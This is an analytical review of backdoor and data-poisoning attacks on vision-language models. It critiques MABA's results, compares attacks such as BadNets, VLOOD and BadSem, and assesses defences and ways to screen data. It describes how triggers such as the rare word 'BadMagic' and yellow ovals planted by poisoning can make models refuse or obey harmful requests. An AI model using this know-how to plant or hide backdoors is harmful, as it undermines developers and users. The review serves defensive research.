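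It is also doubtful that these figures belong to MABA. In the 2024 version, the single central oval has exactly the same success rates and CIDEr scores on COCO at all three poisoning rates as MABA has in the supplementary material. MABA*'s COCO results at 0.2% and 0.5% are identical to those of another early attack, which brought out yellow by adjusting the image's frequencies and whose description doesn't mention adding symbols to the question. New training runs with different triggers are unlikely to produce the same numbers to two decimal places, so the researchers probably kept the old results and changed the names. If so, the 0.2% experiment shows that simple triggers work at low poisoning rates, but provides no evidence about attribution or MABA*'s text trigger.

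### The ovals may already suggest a banana

According to the 2024 version, the researchers chose a yellow oval because it resembles a banana, the target output. The CVPR version instead justifies the colour and shape as distinctive. The resemblance could help the attack under domain shift, because a model that already connects yellow ovals with bananas would have less to learn from the poisoned examples. BadNets and Blended use random noise as triggers, so they would not have this advantage.

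A test with five targets addresses part of this concern. On COCO, the attack succeeded 96.46% of the time when the target was a banana, 96.34% for a chair, 96.83% for drugs, 96.29% for a bomb and 96.75% for a weapon. A yellow oval looks nothing like a chair, so the model can evidently learn to connect a trigger with a target it doesn't resemble.

The supplementary material does not specify the attack used or mention any domain shift. But the success rate and CIDEr score for the banana match those of the central oval after matched training in the 2024 version, so the test probably used matched data. Success rates were above 96% for every target, so a resemblance could hardly have raised them. It could still help when the training pictures have a different style and the learned connection is weaker. Repeating the restyled tests with a chair as the target would show whether it does.

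### The study does not isolate the effect of attribution

Liang and colleagues compare MABA with BadNets, but the attacks differ in much more than where they place the trigger. MABA's trigger is yellow instead of random noise, has a regular shape, repeats across the selected regions and may resemble the target. Any of these differences could explain MABA's higher scores. Repetition is a particularly plausible cause, because a fixed pattern spread over much of the image makes MABA more like Blended. To measure the effect of using attribution to choose the regions, the researchers would have to place the same ovals over the same amount of each picture, once in the selected regions and once at random, and they don't report doing this.

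The nearest substitute is the central oval, which the researchers placed without attribution. In models trained on the two restyled sets, the oval attack succeeded on 93.74% and 76.98% of triggered COCO photographs. The 2024 version's headline improvement of 86% matches the difference between 93.74% and BadNets' 7.68%, so most of the improvement over BadNets existed before the researchers introduced attribution.

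Dividing the central oval's results by its matched rate of 96.46% gives ASR-G values of 0.97 and 0.80, which are higher than MABA's 0.81 and 0.77 on OpenFlamingo. Because the central oval was larger than the ovals in MABA's grid, and its values cover only COCO while MABA's appear to average COCO and Flickr30K, the comparison does not show that attribution made the attack worse. But the fixed oval did at least as well on the available figures, so they don't support crediting the placement method with MABA's gain.

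## What do the results mean for models fine-tuned on other people's data?

*BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark published in November 2025, independently tested MABA*, the version with triggers in both the image and the question. The attack worked well on two newer models, but almost entirely because of its text trigger, and a single rare word worked about as well. Simple attacks are therefore a greater threat than MABA's placement method to developers who tune models on outside data.

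### MABA* works mainly through its text trigger

The benchmark's researchers mixed about 200 poisoned examples into 20,000 clean ones (roughly 1%) and pursued five attack goals. The table shows success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent. For the middle columns, the researchers trained with both MABA* triggers but tested with only one. The last column is for a separate attack whose trigger is the made-up word "BadMagic".

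| Attack goal | MABA*, both triggers | Symbols only | Image trigger only | Rare word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Add a fixed sentence | 99.1 | 98.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Obey harmful requests | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Call a car a banana | 62.5 | 47.7 | 8.3 | 73.0 |
| Describe the Mona Lisa instead | 99.1 | 97.6 | 1.5 | 98.4 |

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MABA* succeeded at least 96.2% of the time for four of the goals and 50.1% of the time for the car and banana goal, where the rare word succeeded 77.5% of the time.

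The image trigger made some difference when the answer depended on what the picture showed. For the car and banana, it added about 15 percentage points on LLaVA and 12 on Qwen. The researchers chose the image regions with Grad-CAM, a simpler attribution method, so this is not an exact replication of MABA*.

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* tested a text trigger alone, with no ovals added to the image. The researchers inserted a short symbol sequence into the question at the point where a language model scored the result as most fluent. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on four models.

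Neither test involved domain shift, since the training and test examples came from the same collections. The results show that MABA*'s text trigger works on other models, but neither test independently checked whether its image trigger survives restyling.

### Photographs from another collection are often enough

Restyled pictures are an unusual kind of mismatch. An attacker poisoning a photo-captioning model can easily find photographs, but probably not the ones the model's users will supply. Lyu and colleagues tested this more ordinary mismatch with an attack called VLOOD. They further trained a model already tuned on one dataset, using an even mix of clean and poisoned examples from another, and then tested it on the first.

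Even BadNets, which here used a white square in the corner of the image as its trigger, succeeded on at least 99.2% of triggered images in all three captioning tests on BLIP-2. But it also made the model's captions for trigger-free images worse. Their CIDEr score on Flickr8k fell from 113.5 to 50.0, a drop that a developer would probably notice. VLOOD kept the score at 115.0 and still succeeded 99.9% of the time. It penalises the model when its outputs on clean images differ from the original model's, and it adjusts the balance between clean and poisoned examples during training.

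These results are compatible with the failure of BadNets after restyling, because Lyu and colleagues' attacker controls all of training and poisons half of the examples instead of 5%. Both collections also consist of photographs, and in the mixing experiment a small share of ordinary photographs was enough to make the patch work again.

BadSem, the main attack in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, is closer to what a data contributor could do, because it requires no control over training. Its trigger is a mismatch between the question and the picture, such as a question about a dog's tie when the picture shows a cat. The researchers planted the backdoor using one of two question-answering datasets, VQAv2 and GQA, and tested it on the other.

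When the researchers trained on VQAv2 with altered questions, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 78% and 91% on GQA. When they trained on GQA and tested on VQAv2, every version of the attack succeeded at least 92% of the time. The scoring was generous, because they tried several mismatches on each example and counted a success if any of them worked, but the backdoors clearly survived the change of dataset.

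An attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's own data when both sides use everyday photographs and ordinary questions. The tests did not cover larger differences, such as training on photographs and using the model on medical scans.

Text-only training data can also create a backdoor that an image later activates. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted text backdoors in 13 vision-language models, using 16 combinations of trigger and target behaviour. They then searched for small changes to an image that would make the model represent part of it like the trigger word. The method depends on the model converting images and words into the same kind of vector, as many do. An attacker also needs the tuned model's parameters and knowledge of the original trigger, so someone who only contributes data could not use this method.

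To test distribution shift, Wang and colleagues used 100 COCO photographs with the prompt "Describe the image", which differed from the training text. They report that the altered images consistently made the target behaviour more common, although in the caption to their results they claim this only for most of the scores. They also excluded 26 of the 208 backdoored models. Some of these gave empty or non-English answers, and others showed the target behaviour even without a trigger. They describe these models as failing to carry the intended backdoor over from text-only training to realistic inputs. Excluding these models makes the attack look more reliable than it was across all 208.

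### Clean data may not drown out the poison

The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data, so a low poisoning rate isn't necessarily reassuring. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

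BadSem includes a small comparison of the same kind, using Qwen2-VL-7B and altered questions about objects. With 50 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 47.2% of the time when the training data included 1,000 clean examples and 94.9% of the time when it included 5,000. The extra clean data did not weaken the backdoor and may have strengthened it.

This comparison needs caution because training on the larger set also took about five times as many steps. The results also varied a lot, with 150 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones reaching only 35.9%. If the clean data did help, it may have taught the model when not to produce the target output, which could tie that output more closely to the trigger.

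The figure of 250 does not apply to LVLMs, because the number needed depends on the trigger. In *BackdoorVLM*, about 200 poisoned examples were enough for a rare word to make LLaVA refuse every triggered request, but an image patch never worked. With about 1,000 poisoned examples in a training set of similar size, the patch worked 99.0% of the time. The broader lesson still seems to hold, since the 0.2% experiment with 350,000 examples also produced strong backdoors.

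A developer might try to weaken a backdoor by adding clean photographs from the domain where the model will be used. These photographs contain no triggers, so none of them pairs a trigger with a correct answer. They could make the model more familiar with ordinary photographs, but it is unclear whether that would strengthen or weaken the backdoor.

### Tuning fewer parameters is an uncertain defence

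Liang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of parameters that instruction tuning can change. They base this on an experiment with LLaVA in which only about 3 million parameters were tunable, compared with 1.047 billion in OpenFlamingo. None of the eight attacks they tried, including MABA and MABA*, succeeded more than 3.2% of the time.

It is hard to tell whether the limit blocked the backdoors in particular or kept the model from learning much at all. The CIDEr scores were about 50, but the researchers don't name the test dataset. A score of 50 would be poor for COCO, where the tuned OpenFlamingo models scored above 80, but normal for Flickr30K, where they scored between about 38 and 56. The researchers also give no score for LLaVA before tuning or after tuning on clean data, so we can't tell how much the model learned from the unpoisoned examples.

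*BackdoorVLM* tested different parts of LLaVA separately, with a patch trigger and a 5% poisoning rate. The backdoor made the model refuse to answer 99.8% of the time when the researchers tuned only the vision encoder, and 99.6% of the time when they tuned only the language model. With LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices, on the language model and the connecting layer, the rate was 99.5%. The researchers did not tune the connecting layer alone, which would have been the closest comparison with the 3-million-parameter experiment.

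The VLOOD experiments are closer to that setting because Lyu and colleagues trained only the module that connects BLIP-2's vision encoder to its language model. BadNets still succeeded almost every time. This weakens the explanation that BLIP-2 resisted MABA because tuning changes relatively few of its parameters, although Lyu and colleagues used a much higher poisoning rate.

*Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning* (2025) also assumes that developers train only adapters or text embeddings, but it doesn't treat this restriction as enough protection. According to Wang and colleagues, the method also varies the inputs during training and penalises unusual activations, to keep the model from memorising the link between a trigger and its target.

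A very strict limit on tunable parameters may still help, since none of these other experiments tuned as few as 3 million. To show this, researchers would need to vary the number of tunable parameters in one model and measure both the attack's success rate and what the model learns from clean examples. For now, a developer who uses LoRA or trains only a connecting module has no good reason to think that doing so protects against backdoors.

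### Other defences have mixed results

Some defences screen for poisoned examples before or during training. Spectral Signatures looks for outliers in a model's internal representations, and Beatrix looks for unusual patterns of activation within each class. Lyu and colleagues tried both against VLOOD, using different collections for training and testing, and the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. Beatrix found only 3.57% of the poisoned samples. Beatrix was designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, whereas a captioning model can write almost anything.

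BYE is a newer filter designed for multimodal models. Wang and colleagues explain that it looks for abnormal entropy in the attention between images and text, meaning attention that is unusually concentrated or spread out. It needs no clean reference data, so it is useful to a developer who doesn't know which sources to trust.

Retraining on clean data did little against BadSem. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* reports that further tuning on 500 clean examples lowered the attack success rate by at most about 10 percentage points, from 91.0% to 81.0%. A system prompt telling the model not to answer misleading or unsafe questions helped even less, and the success rate often rose slightly. The researchers used matched data for these tests.

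A side result from Lyu and colleagues suggests a stronger kind of retraining. When they used VLOOD's penalty for departing from the original model on clean images, without its other adjustments, the success rate on triggered images fell from 99.9% to zero, even though half of the training examples still taught the backdoor. They treated this as a problem for the attacker, but a developer with a trusted earlier model and some trusted images could try the same penalty. The developer would have to check that it doesn't also block useful learning, because the original model in this experiment already knew the captioning task.

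CleanSight, published at CVPR in 2026, acts once the model is in use. It purifies the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. Its advantage is that it works on the user's actual picture, whatever the training pictures looked like.

Attention-based defences may remove some triggers more easily than others. In heat maps from *BackdoorVLM*, the backdoored model's attention was concentrated on a BadNets patch but spread out over a Blended pattern. A defence that removes a few suspicious regions could therefore miss part of the Blended pattern, which is also the image trigger that best survives restyling. A convincing test of such a defence would train the model on restyled pictures, test it on ordinary photographs, and include both Blended and BadNets triggers.

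Another proposal is to use a model with cross-attention, which keeps image and text representations more separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for an image to activate a text backdoor, but their evidence is preliminary and covers only this type of attack. Liang and colleagues easily planted ordinary image backdoors in OpenFlamingo, which uses cross-attention.

### Checking the data

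Text triggers are the most reliable in these studies, and some are also the easiest to look for. A developer can search the instructions for rare strings, unusual brackets and sentences that recur in unrelated questions. This search would probably find "BadMagic" and MABA*'s symbols, but not BadSem, whose questions look normal without the picture.

The answers deserve at least as much attention, because most of these attacks have to include the target output in the training data. A banana in a caption for a ski slope is suspicious even if the reviewer can't see the trigger. Another vision-language model can check for such errors automatically. BadSem used three models and a majority vote to confirm that its questions did not match the pictures, and a developer could find those questions the same way.

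Some poisoned examples would pass this check. Shadowcast, another attack in *BackdoorVLM*, subtly alters a picture so that the model represents it as a different object, while the text still fits what a person sees. It failed completely in the benchmark, but the researchers tested it on a substitution between a car and a banana, and they note that its design suits substitutions between similar concepts.

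A small random sample can easily miss poisoned examples when the poisoning rate is low. If 0.2% of the examples are poisoned, a sample of 500 has about a 37% chance of containing none. A reviewer would need about 1,500 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one, and would still have to recognise it. At a 5% rate, 59 examples would be enough. Automatic checks of the whole dataset are therefore more useful than a brief manual review.

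### Testing the tuned model

A good score on ordinary inputs is little evidence that a model has no backdoor, so the developer also has to test possible triggers. It makes sense to try rare words, symbols, patches and patterns that cover the whole image, and to record how often each one changes the answer. Running the same tests on the model from before fine-tuning would help to distinguish a backdoor from confusion caused by a strange input.

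The test pictures should include some that resemble the tuning data and some that resemble users' pictures. As BadNets showed, a backdoor that fails on ordinary photographs can still work on pictures in the training style. Domain shift offers little protection if the attacker can choose the picture, because they can upload one in that style. It helps more when the attacker can't control the rest of the scene, for example when the trigger is a sticker in front of someone else's camera.

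Triggers also need testing in combination. *BackdoorVLM* trained Qwen with extra examples that contained only half of the MABA* trigger and kept the normal answer. Afterwards, the model refused 7.3% of the time when given the symbols alone, and every time when given both the symbols and the image pattern. A developer who tested only the symbols could easily mistake this backdoor for an occasional error.

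No list of triggers can be complete, and BadSem shows how narrow a backdoor can be. A model trained to respond to mismatched colours responded to mismatched objects at most about 21% of the time, and usually much less. Because a clean test result can't rule out a backdoor, developers should also record where each training example came from. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, they can remove its examples and tune again from the original model, instead of trying to erase the backdoor from the tuned one.
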